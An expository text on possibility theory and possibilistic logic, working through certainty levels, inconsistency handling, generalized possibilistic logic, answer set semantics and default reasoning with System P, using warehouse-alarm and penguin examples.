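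Its proper target is any attempt to treat uncertainty as if it were partial truth. Propositions about which someone is merely uncertain do obey all the classical equivalences, since each is in fact true or false. If degrees of uncertainty were truth-functional, Elkan's result would reduce them to two values. Every workable theory of uncertainty must give up truth-functionality somewhere, and the theories differ in where they do so:

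| Do the degrees of A and B fix the degree of ... | not A | A and B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth, in fuzzy logic | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability | yes | no | no |
| Possibility | no | no | yes |
| Certainty | no | yes | no |

With belief functions, the degrees of "A and B", "A or B" and "not A" cannot in general be calculated from the degrees of A and B alone. Confusion about when such calculations are valid has contributed to a lasting criticism of possibility theory. Cheeseman claimed that the theory always sets the possibility of "A and B" to the lower of the possibilities of A and B. Dubois and Prade replied that this lower value is only an upper limit.

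In Zadeh's reading of vague words, the same curve can give both degrees of truth and degrees of possibility. Suppose the curve for "tall" is 0 at a height of 1.70 metres, 0.5 at 1.75, 0.8 at 1.80, and 1 from 1.85 upwards. For someone who knows that John is 1.75 metres tall, "John is tall" is true to degree 0.5. For someone who has only been told that John is tall, the curve gives the possibility of each height. That person can also assess a precise proposition, such as "John is at least 1.80 metres tall", which is either true or false. If heights are measured in steps of five centimetres, this proposition has possibility 1, because heights from 1.85 upwards are fully possible. Its certainty is 0.5, which is 1 minus the possibility of 1.75, the most possible height that would make it false.

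Rules can also involve either degrees of truth or degrees of certainty. "The taller someone is, the heavier they are" relates two matters of degree and involves no doubt. "The taller someone is, the more certain it is that they play basketball" relates height to certainty about a conclusion that is either true or false.

Cheeseman proposed that vagueness is uncertainty about meaning, to be described by a probability distribution over possible meanings. Dubois and Prade accept this definition and use it to derive fuzzy sets, which supplies the numbers on such a curve. Suppose each speaker takes "young" to mean "no older than some age", and seven speakers in ten put the limit at 28 or above. Then 28 fits the word to degree 0.7. Any two such ranges of ages are nested, one inside the other, so the curve shows exactly how the speakers divide, and reading it as a possibility distribution loses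 no information. If speakers' ranges overlap without being nested, the curve is only an approximation, though Dubois and Prade consider it a very good one as long as some age counts as young for everybody. Because these levels are proportions of speakers, their differences and ratios have a meaning, unlike those of the levels in a ranking of a colleague's habits.

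## Possibilistic logic: reasoning from statements that are more or less certain

Twenty yes-or-no questions give more than a million possible states, too many for a person to rank one by one. But people can state a handful of beliefs and say which they hold more firmly. If the number of states is finite, such a list can express the same information as a ranking. Possibilistic logic is a calculus for drawing conclusions from the list without first working out the ranking.

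### Formulas with certainty levels

A *possibilistic formula* is a pair (p, α), in which p is an ordinary formula of classical logic and α is a certainty level above 0. It means

N(p) ≥ α.

The level is a lower bound, so someone who asserts (p, 0.6) may know other things that make p more certain. A *possibilistic knowledge base* is a set of such formulas. A conjunction is as certain as its least certain part, so (p and q, α) is equivalent to the two formulas (p, α) and (q, α). A program can therefore split every formula into small pieces before it starts reasoning.

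Suppose someone is reconstructing a night's events at a warehouse and believes three things:

- (if the alarm rang, the guard was called; 0.8)
- (the alarm rang; 0.6)
- (the guard was not called; 0.3)

The rule about the guard might be standing procedure. The belief about the alarm might come from a neighbour's report, and the belief that nobody called the guard might come from a colleague's vague impression.

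The logic takes over the axioms of classical logic, each with certainty 1, and adds two rules of inference. *Certainty weakening* allows a step from (p, α) to (p, β) for any lower level β. *Modus ponens* leads from (p, α) and (if p then q, α) to (q, α). If the two premises have different levels, one weakens the more certain premise to the level of the other, which gives the rule in its usual form:

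from (p, α) and (if p then q, β), infer (q, min(α, β)).

The minimum follows from the definition of certainty. Whenever p and "if p then q" are both true, q is true, so q is at least as certain as their conjunction, which is as certain as the less certain of the two. Dubois and Prade trace the idea that a conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise back to Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle. In the warehouse example, the rule gives "the guard was called" at level 0.6.

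Programs mostly use a third rule, *resolution*, which is valid in the same logic:

from (not p or q, α) and (p or r, β), infer (q or r, min(α, β)).

To find out how certain p is, a program adds (not p, 1) to the base and looks for a contradiction. The level of the contradiction is the certainty of p. To test "the guard was called", the program adds "the guard was not called" at level 1. Resolving this with the 0.8 rule gives "the alarm did not ring" at 0.8, which contradicts "the alarm rang" at 0.6, so the contradiction has level 0.6. If a proposition has several proofs, its certainty is the highest level among them.

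### Which states the formulas leave possible

The meaning of a knowledge base is the possibility distribution that the minimum specificity principle selects for it. Since each formula puts a ceiling on the states in which it is false, and the lowest ceiling applies, a state loses possibility according to the most certain formula it violates:

π(s) = 1 − (the highest level of any formula that is false in s),

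and π(s) = 1 if s violates no formula. The warehouse has four states:

| State | Formulas it violates | Possibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alarm rang, guard called | "the guard was not called" (0.3) | 0.7 |
| alarm rang, guard not called | "if the alarm rang, the guard was called" (0.8) | 0.2 |
| alarm did not ring, guard called | "the alarm rang" (0.6), "the guard was not called" (0.3) | 0.4 |
| alarm did not ring, guard not called | "the alarm rang" (0.6) | 0.4 |

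The most plausible state in which nobody called the guard has possibility 0.4, so "the guard was called" has certainty 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, as in the proof.

The agreement holds for every base. A base *entails* (p, α) if every possibility distribution that satisfies the base also satisfies N(p) ≥ α. Checking the least specific distribution, the one in the table, is enough, because any other distribution that satisfies the base gives no state a higher level and so makes no proposition less certain. Possibilistic logic is *sound*, meaning the rules derive only what the base entails, and *complete*, meaning they derive everything it entails.

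The two states in which the alarm did not ring have the same level, although one violates two formulas and the other only one. Some related logics count every violation. In penalty logic, each violated formula adds a penalty, which amounts to multiplying the levels 0.4 and 0.7 instead of taking the lower one, so the state that violates both formulas would drop to 0.28. Markov logic, which is popular in machine learning, also adds up the weights of violated formulas and turns the totals into probabilities. The same list of formulas can therefore produce different rankings in Markov logic and possibilistic logic. But as *Generalized Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois, Prade and Schockaert, 2017) explains, any ranking of states that a Markov logic base defines can also come from some possibilistic base, and vice versa.

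### When the formulas contradict each other

No state in the table reaches level 1, so the three beliefs cannot all be true. The *inconsistency level* of a base measures how badly its formulas conflict. It is 1 minus the highest level of any state, here 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and it is also the highest level at which the rules derive a contradiction. One can compute it directly from the formulas by finding the level of the weakest formula in each contradictory set and taking the highest of these levels. In the warehouse, the only such set contains all three beliefs, and the weakest of them has level 0.3.

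Anything follows from a contradiction, so this base yields every proposition at level 0.3, including that the warehouse burned down. A conclusion therefore counts only if its level is above the inconsistency level. "The guard was called" counts, at 0.6, but the colleague's impression that nobody called the guard does not. Formulas above the inconsistency level never contradict each other, so a reasoner who uses only these formulas will not reach contradictory conclusions.

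The investigator then learns for certain from the phone log that nobody called the guard, and adds (the guard was not called, 1). Both states with a call fall to 0, and the other two stay at 0.2 and 0.4. The highest possibility level is now 0.4, so the inconsistency level rises to 0.6.

| | Before the log | After the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistency level | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The guard was called | 0.6 | lost |
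| The alarm rang | 0.6 | lost |
| If the alarm rang, the guard was called | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The guard was not called | lost | 1 |
| The alarm did not ring | no support | 0.8 |

"The guard was called" still has a proof at level 0.6, but it no longer follows because the inconsistency level is now at least that high. The new conclusion, "the alarm did not ring", has certainty 0.8, because the most possible state in which the alarm did ring now has possibility 0.2. Min-based conditioning gives the same answer, since it raises the more possible of the two remaining states to 1 and leaves the other at 0.2. The base still contains every formula, and the logic itself is monotonic. Conclusions are lost only because the inconsistency level has risen to or above the level of their proofs.

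Which belief is dropped depends only on the order of the levels. Had the neighbour's report been at 0.8 and the rule about the guard at 0.6, the investigator would have dropped the rule after seeing the log and kept "the alarm rang" at 0.8. With equal levels, both beliefs would be dropped and the investigator would have no view about the alarm. This use of levels as priorities ties the logic closely to theories of belief revision. It also works for default rules, whose levels come from how specific each rule is. The drawback, known as the drowning effect, is that unrelated beliefs can be lost too. A belief at 0.5 that the back door was locked would also be dropped when the log came in.

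The conclusion about the alarm also depends on reading the rule as a classical implication, which is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the guard was not called, the alarm did not ring". Someone who meant only that the guard is normally called when the alarm rings might not accept the contrapositive with the same certainty. Dubois and Prade grant that a rule is more naturally read as a statement about q given p than as an implication. In their theory, the two readings have the same certainty level whenever N(q given p) is above 0, but only the implication is equivalent to its contrapositive.

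### What an inference costs

Reasoning with levels takes little more work than classical reasoning. The *cut* at level α is the set of formulas whose level is at least α, with the levels removed. The base yields (p, α) exactly when the cut at α entails p in classical logic. A program can test this by checking whether the cut together with "not p" is satisfiable, meaning that some state makes all of these formulas true. If it is not, p follows.

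The cuts are nested, because lowering α only adds formulas. If p follows at one level, it follows at every lower level, so a program can find the highest level by repeatedly halving the range. In the warehouse, the cut at 0.6 contains the rule and the neighbour's report. Adding "the guard was not called" makes it unsatisfiable, so "the guard was called" follows at 0.6 or above. The cut at 0.8 contains only the rule, and adding the same statement leaves it satisfiable, so the highest level is 0.6. This search takes two checks, and a base with a thousand different levels would need about ten. A second search of the same kind finds the inconsistency level.

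Deciding whether a base entails a formula is coNP-complete, as in classical propositional logic, and programmers can build a reasoner on top of any standard satisfiability solver. If the order of the levels is fixed, a program can also translate the base once into a form that lets it answer each later query in polynomial time, though that form may be far larger than the original.

Probabilities allow no such shortcut. If "p or r" has probability at least β and "not p or q" at least α, then "q or r" has probability at least α + β − 1 (or 0, if that is negative). This is the best bound the two premises allow, but Dubois and Prade point out that a system with only this rule is incomplete. For example, suppose three reports each have a probability of at least 2/3, and a verdict certainly follows from any two of them. Every proof of the verdict uses at least two reports and lowers the bound by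 1/3 for each, so the rule can't prove a bound above 1/3. The correct lower bound is 1/2, because at least two reports are false whenever the verdict is false, and the probabilities that the reports are false add up to at most 1. Finding this bound requires considering all three reports together. If each report instead has certainty level λ, a single proof from two of them gives the verdict its correct level, λ.

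### "Not certain that p" and "certain that not p"

Each pair (p, α) in a possibilistic base is a separate constraint on the same state of knowledge, so pairs can be combined only with "and". The base cannot negate a pair or join two with "or". Dubois, Prade and Schockaert illustrate this limit with a coin. Someone tosses it, looks at the result and hides it. An onlooker knows that this person is certain of tails or certain of heads, but not which. Neither (tails, 1) nor (heads, 1) is justified, and (tails or heads, 1) is true of anyone, whether or not they saw the result.

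*Generalized possibilistic logic* removes the restriction. It writes N_λ(p) for "p is certain at least to level λ", with levels from a finite scale 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, and allows "and", "or", "not" and "if" between such expressions. The onlooker's knowledge is then

N₁(tails) or N₁(heads).

Every proposition must appear inside an N, and Ns cannot be nested. A formula therefore describes someone's state of knowledge, never the world directly. The axioms are those of classical logic plus a few about N: if an implication and its premise are both certain to a given degree, so is its conclusion; tautologies are fully certain; certainty to one degree implies certainty to every lower degree; and whatever is certain to any degree is fully possible. This system is also sound and complete.

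The notation distinguishes two statements that people often confuse. N₁(not p) means that a person is certain p is false, while "not N₁(p)" means that they are not certain p is true, perhaps because they have no idea. If the person is totally ignorant, "not N₁(p)" is true and N₁(not p) is false for every undecided p. The expression Π₁(p) means that p is fully possible for the person, so nothing they know counts against it.

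Suppose the investigator now wonders what the night supervisor knows about the call. If we leave partial certainty aside, there are five cases:

| What the investigator can establish | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| N₁(called) | the supervisor knows that someone called the guard |
| N₁(not called) | the supervisor knows that nobody did |
| N₁(called) or N₁(not called), but neither one alone | the supervisor knows the answer, and the investigator does not know which it is |
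| Π₁(called) and Π₁(not called) | the supervisor does not know |
| none of these | the investigator cannot tell whether the supervisor knows |

Classical logic and basic possibilistic logic distinguish only three cases: p follows, "not p" follows, or neither does.

With the extra freedom, a base can have more than one least specific distribution. The onlooker's formula about the coin has two, one that excludes heads and one that excludes tails, because a distribution that excluded neither would violate the formula. If the onlooker assumes that the other person knows no more than the formula requires, the onlooker can conclude whatever holds in both distributions, for instance that the person does not know whether it rained in Lima. The formula alone does not entail this, since the person may have read the weather report.

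The logic can also express that p is all the person knows, by adding that every state in which p is true is fully possible for them. Such a statement may be exponentially long when written out in basic terms, and reasoning with it is harder. A satisfiability solver can still handle ordinary entailment in the logic, but the richer tasks reach the fourth level of the polynomial hierarchy, an ordered series of problem classes whose first level contains classical entailment.

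### "Not known" in answer set programs

The distinction between lacking certainty and being certain of the opposite also appears in answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem by rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that fit them. A rule may have a condition "not c", which holds when c does not follow from the program. This makes the meaning of a program circular, because which facts follow depends on which do not. The standard solution is to guess a set of facts and then check it. The check deletes every rule with a condition "not c" where c is in the set, and drops the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. If the facts that now follow are exactly the guessed ones, the set is an *answer set*, also called a stable model.

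Generalized possibilistic logic gives these rules a direct reading. The rule "a if b and not c" becomes

if N₁(b) and Π₁(not c), then N₁(a).

In words, if b is certain and nothing counts against the falsity of c, then a is certain.

Dubois, Prade and Schockaert (2012), in *Stable Models in Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, found that this works only if the scale has a level between 0 and 1. As a program, the rule "the guard was called if it cannot be shown that the line was dead" has one answer set, in which the guard was called. On a scale with only 0 and 1, a statement is fully possible exactly when its negation is not certain. The formula for the rule then means that either it is certain that the line was dead or it is certain that the guard was called. But the opposite rule, "the line was dead if it cannot be shown that the guard was called", has the same formula, and in its only answer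 set the line was dead.

The levels 0, 1/2 and 1 distinguish the two rules. The formula for the original rule now requires that "called" has certainty 1 or that "dead" has certainty at least 1/2. It has two least specific distributions. One makes "called" fully certain and leaves open whether the line was dead, and the other makes "dead" half certain and leaves open whether the call was made. The middle level marks something that the reasoner has guessed but the rules have not established, and a distribution with an unconfirmed guess does not count as a solution. This leaves only "called", which is the right answer. For the same reason, the rule "the line was dead, if not: the line was dead" has no answer set. Its only least specific distribution makes "dead" half certain, and nothing confirms that guess.

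Rules of this kind can also carry certainty levels. In *Characterizing and Extending Answer Set Semantics using Possibility Theory* (2013), a rule "a if b" with level λ stands for the constraint N(a) ≥ min(N(b), λ). If b is a fact at level 0.8 and λ is 0.6, then a gets level 0.6, as it would by modus ponens. Reasoning backwards gives a different result from possibilistic logic. If the investigator has only the rule about the guard, at 0.8, and the phone log, then "the alarm did not ring" follows at 0.8 in possibilistic logic. Under the constraint, N(called) is 0, so N(rang) must also be 0. This means only that the investigator is not certain that the alarm rang, which is weaker than being certain that it did not. For programs that contain "not", *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) defines solutions by the same guess and check, except that the guessed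 facts have levels, which must also match.

### Levels whose order is only partly known

So far every formula has had a definite place in a single order of certainty, but the investigator may be unable to rank them all this way. The neighbour's report and the standing procedure are different kinds of evidence, and it may not be obvious which is more certain. One remedy is to use symbols for the levels and record only the comparisons the investigator is sure of. Let α be the level of the rule about the guard, β that of the neighbour's report and γ that of the colleague's impression.

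"The guard was called" then has level min(α, β), and "the guard was not called" has level γ. If α and β are both above γ, the investigator can conclude that the guard was called, however α compares with β. That comparison matters once the phone log arrives. The inconsistency level is then min(α, β), "the alarm did not ring" has level α and "the alarm rang" has level β. The investigator can conclude that the alarm did not ring if α is above β, and that it rang if β is above α. An investigator who cannot compare α and β should draw neither conclusion, but the symbols show that this comparison would settle the question.

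Programs do this either by collecting the smallest contradictory sets of formulas and comparing their weakest members, or by tracking which premises support each conclusion. Dubois and Prade also mention a variant in which each unknown level lies within a given interval.

A more radical option is to assert only comparisons, such as "p is more certain than q", without stating levels. Generalized possibilistic logic can express this as "for some level λ, p reaches λ and q does not", but its scale is finite. With the three levels 0, 1/2 and 1, four propositions cannot have strictly decreasing certainty, although that is a reasonable opinion to hold. Dubois, Prade and Schockaert therefore add comparisons to the language as formulas in their own right and allow any number of levels in the underlying scale.

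Their logic distinguishes propositions whose order is unknown from propositions that have no order. Suppose an alarm record is more certain than the conjunction of two witnesses' statements. If all levels lie on one scale, even an unknown one, the conjunction has the level of the less certain statement, so the record must be more certain than at least one of the statements. This conclusion does not follow in the earlier logic on which theirs builds, because that logic allows some propositions to be incomparable. Their logic suits the investigator if the procedure and the neighbour's report have a definite order that the investigator has not worked out, and the earlier logic is suitable if they have no order.

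### Keeping a contradiction where it arose

The inconsistency level is a single number for the whole base. It shows how serious the worst contradiction is, but not what it is about. *Possibility and necessity functions over non-classical logics* (Besnard and Lang 2013, first published in 1994) illustrates the problem with two witnesses to a murder. Both are sure that the murderer was a woman, but one is sure that her hair was blond and the other that it was brown. The first also thinks, less firmly, that she wore glasses and a Chanel suit and drove a BMW. The second is sure that she wore no glasses and thinks that she drove a Fiat. The statements about her hair contradict each other at level 1, which raises the inconsistency level to 1, so no statement is certain enough to be kept, not even that the murderer was a woman.

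Besnard and Lang replace the classical logic under the certainty levels with a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a proposition and its negation do not entail everything else. Both can then have positive certainty. The smaller of their two levels measures how contradictory the information about that proposition is, and the reasoner accepts whichever of the two is more certain. In the murder example, the reasoner sensibly concludes that the killer was a woman who wore a Chanel suit and no glasses, and leaves her hair and car undecided.

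Jain and Basu (2026), in *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency*, develop the idea into a logic with a proof system that is sound, and complete for finite sets of formulas. The underlying paraconsistent logic has an extra symbol for "p is consistent". Together, p and "not p" do not make everything follow, as they would in classical logic, unless "p is consistent" is added. This separates two quantities that coincide in ordinary possibilistic logic. *Contradictoriness* is the highest level at which some proposition in the base holds together with its negation. *Triviality* is the highest level at which everything follows.

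Jain and Basu give the example of a self-driving car. The camera detects a pedestrian with certainty 0.85, the radar detects none with certainty 0.75, and another sensor reports a red light with certainty 0.9. Contradictoriness is 0.75 and triviality is 0, so the car can slow down because its sensors disagree and still act on the red light. Ordinary possibilistic logic can also handle this example, although Jain and Basu write that it cannot work in such situations. Its inconsistency level is also 0.75, and both the pedestrian at 0.85 and the red light at 0.9 lie above it. Their logic would have an advantage if the red light were reported with certainty of, say, 0.6. Ordinary possibilistic logic would then lose that report because of the unrelated conflict over the pedestrian, while theirs would keep it at 0.6.

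A logic that tolerates contradictions also loses some of the inferences that could resolve them. In the warehouse example, once the phone log is added, Jain and Basu's logic gives "the guard was not called" certainty 1, and both "the guard was called" and "the alarm rang" certainty 0.6. It gives no support to "the alarm did not ring", because the backward step from "no call" to "no alarm" is invalid when the guard could have been both called and not called. If the investigator adds, with certainty 1, that "the guard was called" is consistent, the step becomes valid again. "The alarm did not ring" then returns at 0.8, and triviality rises to 0.6, the inconsistency level in ordinary possibilistic logic.

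## Default rules that allow exceptions

In possibilistic logic, someone has to supply the certainty levels, and rules with exceptions give the right conclusions only if those levels are in the right order. Suppose a program holds "if it is a bird, it flies" and "if it is a penguin, it does not fly" as formulas, and learns that Tweety is a penguin. It concludes that Tweety does not fly if the penguin formula has the higher level, and that Tweety flies if the bird formula does. Dubois and Prade derive the levels from the rules themselves by treating each rule as a condition on the ranking of states instead of as a formula.

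### Examples that are more plausible than exceptions

A *default rule* has the form "generally, if p then q". Its examples are the states in which p and q are both true, and its exceptions are the states in which p is true and q is false. A possibility distribution satisfies the rule if

Π(p and q) > Π(p and not q),

so the most plausible example has to be more plausible than the most plausible exception. A *strict rule*, such as "all penguins are birds", imposes the harsher condition Π(p and not q) = 0, which makes exceptions impossible. Both definitions appear in this form in Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (1996), in *Coping with the Limitations of Rational Inference*.

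A default rule "if p, then generally q" holds exactly when "p and q" is more possible than "p and not q". This is equivalent to N(q given p) > 0, which means that someone who learns only p becomes at least slightly certain of q. Equivalently, q is true in all the most plausible states in which p is true.

Here is one ranking that satisfies "birds fly", "penguins do not fly" and the strict rule "all penguins are birds":

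| Bird | Penguin | Flies | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 2/3 |
| yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1/3 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 |

Among birds, the most plausible flying state has possibility 1 and the most plausible non-flying state has possibility 2/3. Among penguins, the corresponding levels are 1/3 for flying and 2/3 for not flying. A non-flying penguin is an exception to "birds fly" that remains possible at a lower level. The classical rule "if it is a bird, it flies" is false of such a penguin, so asserting the rule as true means denying that the penguin exists.

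Several classical forms of argument fail for default rules, and the table has a counterexample to each. Adding a condition can reverse a conclusion, since birds generally fly but birds that are penguins do not. Rules do not always chain, since all penguins are birds and birds generally fly, but penguins do not. Contraposition, which swaps the two halves of a rule and negates both, can also fail. Birds are generally not penguins, because the most plausible case of a bird that is not a penguin is at level 1 and the most plausible case of a penguin is at 2/3. But the contrapositive, "penguins are generally not birds", is absurd, and the table does not support it.

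In a default rule, "normally" has to relate the condition to the conclusion. Putting it in front of a classical implication, as in "normally, if p then q", loses that relation, as Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor explain in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*. For example, "normally, either it is not a penguin or it flies" is true simply because things are normally not penguins. In the table, this implication has certainty 1/3, because the most plausible state that violates it, the non-flying penguin, has possibility 2/3. But the certainty of "it flies" given "it is a penguin" is 0.

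A default rule "if p, then generally q" applies when p is all the information available about the case. A program therefore should not apply "birds fly" as soon as it finds "bird" among its facts, the way early expert systems applied their rules. It should combine all its facts about Tweety into one condition, "bird and penguin", and work out what generally holds under that condition. The rules constrain the ranking, and the facts select which states to consider. This keeps general knowledge separate from information about the case, as plausible reasoning requires.

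### What holds in every ranking that fits the rules

The table shows only one of many rankings that satisfy the three rules. For instance, lowering the possibility of the two states without birds to 1/2 would still satisfy them all. The cautious policy is to accept a conclusion only if it holds in every ranking that satisfies the rules.

This policy gives exactly the conclusions of *System P*, a set of postulates that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proposed for any sensible way of reasoning with defaults. The P stands for "preferential", because the reasoner prefers more normal states. In the version that Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, use, there are six:

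| Postulate | In plain words |
| --- | --- |
| Reflexivity | If p, then generally p. |
| Left logical equivalence | Conditions that are logically equivalent have the same conclusions. |
| Right weakening | Whatever follows logically from a conclusion is also a conclusion. |
| And | If p generally brings q, and p generally brings r, then p generally brings both together. |
| Or | If p generally brings r, and q generally brings r, then "p or q" generally brings r. |
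| Cautious monotony | If p generally brings q, and p generally brings r, then "p and q" generally brings r. |

Any ranking satisfies all six. "And" holds because if the most plausible birds all fly and all lay eggs, then they all do both. Cautious monotony holds in the same example because the most plausible birds all fly, so they are also the most plausible flying birds, and they lay eggs. Learning something already expected therefore cannot overturn a conclusion. "Or" holds because the most plausible states in which "p or q" is true are among the most plausible p-states or the most plausible q-states, and r is true in all of these.

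Every ranking obeys the postulates, so any conclusion they yield from a set of rules holds in every ranking that satisfies the rules. For worlds ranked in layers, Lehmann and Magidor proved the less obvious converse, that the postulates yield every conclusion that holds in all the rankings satisfying the rules. Dubois and Prade proved the same equivalence for possibility distributions.

One can also test directly whether "generally, if p then q" is a System P conclusion by adding the opposite rule, "generally, if p then not q", and checking whether any ranking satisfies the enlarged set. If none does, the original conclusion follows. The test still works when a ranking puts q and "not q" level given p, because that layer can be split in favour of "not q". Splitting a layer never breaks a rule, since a rule only requires one level to be strictly above another.

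The three penguin rules, for example, imply that birds are generally not penguins, although this is not one of the rules. Suppose some of the most plausible birds were penguins. They would fly, by the rule "birds fly". But since all penguins are birds, they would also be among the most plausible penguins, so they would not fly, by the rule "penguins do not fly". No ranking can satisfy both requirements, so the most plausible birds are not penguins.

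Now take the single rule "birds fly" and ask about red birds. Benferhat and colleagues give three rankings that satisfy the rule, and these are their levels for the four kinds of bird, with numbers filled in:

| | Colour irrelevant | Red birds grounded | Red birds undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flies, not red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| flies, red | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| does not fly, red | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
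| does not fly, not red | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Do red birds fly? | yes | no | no verdict |

In every column the best flying bird is above the best non-flying one, so "birds fly" holds. The columns differ on whether red birds fly, so System P gives no conclusion about them. This is a serious weakness in practice, because every actual bird has countless features that the rules don't cover. If any of these features can block the conclusion, "birds fly" applies only to a creature about which we know nothing except that it is a bird. Classical logic doesn't have this problem, since "it is a bird", "it is red" and "if it is a bird, it flies" together imply that it flies.

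### Near-certain probabilities and rules with three values

The caution of System P is no peculiarity of possibility degrees, since two quite different readings of a default rule lead to the same conclusions. Ernest Adams, a philosopher who worked on the logic of conditionals, read "generally, if p then q" as a statement that the probability of q given p is extremely high. A conclusion follows from a set of rules, in his sense, if one can push its conditional probability as close to 1 as one likes by bringing those of the rules close enough to 1. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be some δ > 0 such that any probability distribution that gives each rule at least 1 − δ gives the conclusion at least 1 − ε. (The distribution also has to give every condition a positive probability.)

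"And" passes this test. If q and r each have a probability of at least 1 − δ given p, the two together have at least 1 − 2δ, so δ = ε/2 is enough. The inference from "birds fly" to "red birds fly" fails it. Suppose that one bird in a thousand is red, that no red bird flies and that all other birds do. The probability that a bird flies is then 0.999, and the probability that a red bird flies is 0. Making red birds rarer brings the first probability as close to 1 as one likes, while the second stays at 0. A high frequency in a population need not hold in a small enough part of it.

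Lehmann and Magidor showed that for finite, consistent sets of rules Adams's conclusions are those of System P, and their proof turns a ranking into probabilities. Each layer receives ε times the total weight of the layer above, and the states within a layer share its weight equally. With the penguin ranking, the three normal states share the largest weight, the two states at 2/3 share ε times as much, and the flying penguin gets ε times as much again:

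| ε | Probability that a bird flies | Probability that a penguin does not fly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

As ε shrinks, both probabilities approach 1. But the probability that a non-flying bird is a penguin is 1/2 for every ε, because the two kinds of non-flying bird lie in the same layer. So neither the ranking nor the probabilities support "non-flying birds are generally penguins".

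The other reading uses no numbers. De Finetti suggested in the 1930s that a conditional statement can have three values. "If it is a bird, it flies" is true of a flying bird, false of a non-flying bird and inapplicable to a stone. *Conditional objects as nonmonotonic consequence relationships* (Dubois and Prade, 1994) builds a logic of defaults on such three-valued statements, called *conditional objects*. A combination of rules is false of a state if any of the rules is false of it, true if at least one is true and none is false, and inapplicable if none applies. A rule follows from the combination if the combination is true only of examples of the rule and every exception to the rule makes the combination false.

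The defaults "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" together entail "birds that are penguins do not fly". Their combination is true of a non-flying penguin that is a bird, which is an example of the new rule. The only exceptions to the new rule are flying penguins that are birds, and they make the combination false. "Red birds fly" does not follow from "birds fly", because a flying blue bird makes "birds fly" true but is not an example of "red birds fly". This logic also agrees with System P when one may combine any selection of the given rules.

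This agreement shows that the six postulates do not depend on the choice of maximum and minimum, or on having an ordinal scale. Treating exceptions as negligible, whether in plausibility or in probability, leads to the same core. But the three accounts are hardly independent evidence for it. Lehmann and Magidor's construction turns a ranking directly into a family of probabilities, so the plausibility and probability readings agree because they have nearly the same structure.

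Nor does the agreement extend to "generally" in the everyday sense of "in most cases". If each of ten properties belongs to 90 per cent of birds, it may be that no bird has all ten, yet "And" gives the conclusion that birds generally do. The probabilities behind System P have to be close to 1 without limit, or else of the special big-stepped kind in which each state outweighs all less probable ones together. And the three readings are equally unhelpful about red birds, so their agreement gives no guidance on how to go beyond the cautious core. (Whether people reason in this way is a question for experiments.)

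### Making every state as normal as the rules allow

Each single ranking does obey a seventh postulate, *rational monotony*:

If p generally brings q, and p does not generally bring "not r", then "p and r" generally brings q.

If birds generally fly, and birds are not generally non-red, then red birds generally fly. The second condition means that some of the most plausible birds are red. These are also the most plausible red birds, and they fly because all the most plausible birds do. In the table of red birds, the conclusion fails in the two rankings without a "yes" because both place every red bird below the most plausible bird of another colour.

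Lehmann and Magidor defend the postulate by arguing that a reasoner should not have to withdraw a conclusion after learning a fact they had no reason to expect to be false. John Pollock and other philosophers of conditionals have objected to the analogous principle for "if it were the case that". Lehmann and Magidor reply that those objections do not apply to defaults, because a default describes what to conclude from given information and does not refer to the actual state of the world.

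Rational monotony cannot serve as a rule of derivation like the other six postulates, because one of its premises is that some conclusion does *not* hold. From "birds fly" alone, System P yields neither "birds are generally not red" nor "red birds fly", so its set of conclusions violates rational monotony. Adding either conclusion fixes the violation, but the conclusions common to all the repaired sets are just those of System P. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the sets of conclusions that obey all seven postulates are exactly those that come from a single ranking. A reasoner who wants to draw more conclusions than System P does and still obey rational monotony therefore has to choose a ranking.

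The minimum specificity principle selects the ranking that places each state as high as the rules allow. If any ranking satisfies the rules, there is exactly one such highest ranking. Suppose two rankings both satisfy "generally, if p then q", and a third gives every state the higher of its two positions. In the third ranking, the highest state where p is true and q is false takes its position from one of the first two. That ranking places some state where p and q are both true strictly above it, and the third ranking places that state at least as high. The third ranking therefore also satisfies the rule, so the rankings that fit the rules have a single highest one.

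Benferhat and colleagues also describe two weaker requirements. The first is that a feature absent from all the rules should never change a state's level, which is enough to conclude that red birds fly. The second is that a state should be fully normal exactly when it violates no rule. With this requirement, "birds fly" and "animals with legs walk" imply that birds with legs fly. The first requirement does not support that conclusion because the rules mention legs. The least specific ranking meets both requirements and yields more conclusions than either.

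A simple procedure finds it, layer by layer from the top:

1. Set aside as impossible every state that violates a strict rule.
2. Form a layer from all remaining states that are not exceptions to any default rule still in force.
3. If there are no such states, stop, because the rules contradict each other.
4. Drop every rule that has an example in the new layer. All its exceptions will end up in lower layers, so it is now satisfied.
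5. Return to step 2 until no states remain.

For the penguin rules, step 1 removes the two states in which a penguin is not a bird. Six states remain, and two default rules apply to them.

| Round | Rules in force | States in the new layer | Rule dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | birds fly; penguins do not fly | non-bird that flies; non-bird that does not; flying bird that is not a penguin | birds fly |
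| 2 | penguins do not fly | non-flying bird that is not a penguin; non-flying penguin | penguins do not fly |
| 3 | none | flying penguin | none |

The procedure holds back the non-flying penguin in round 1 because it is an exception to "birds fly", although it is a typical penguin. This is how the procedure identifies the penguin rule as the more specific of the two without being given that information. It holds back the flying penguin for two rounds as an exception to "penguins do not fly". Assigning 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to the three layers and 0 to the impossible states gives the table of eight states shown earlier. The spacing is arbitrary, and 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 would work as well.

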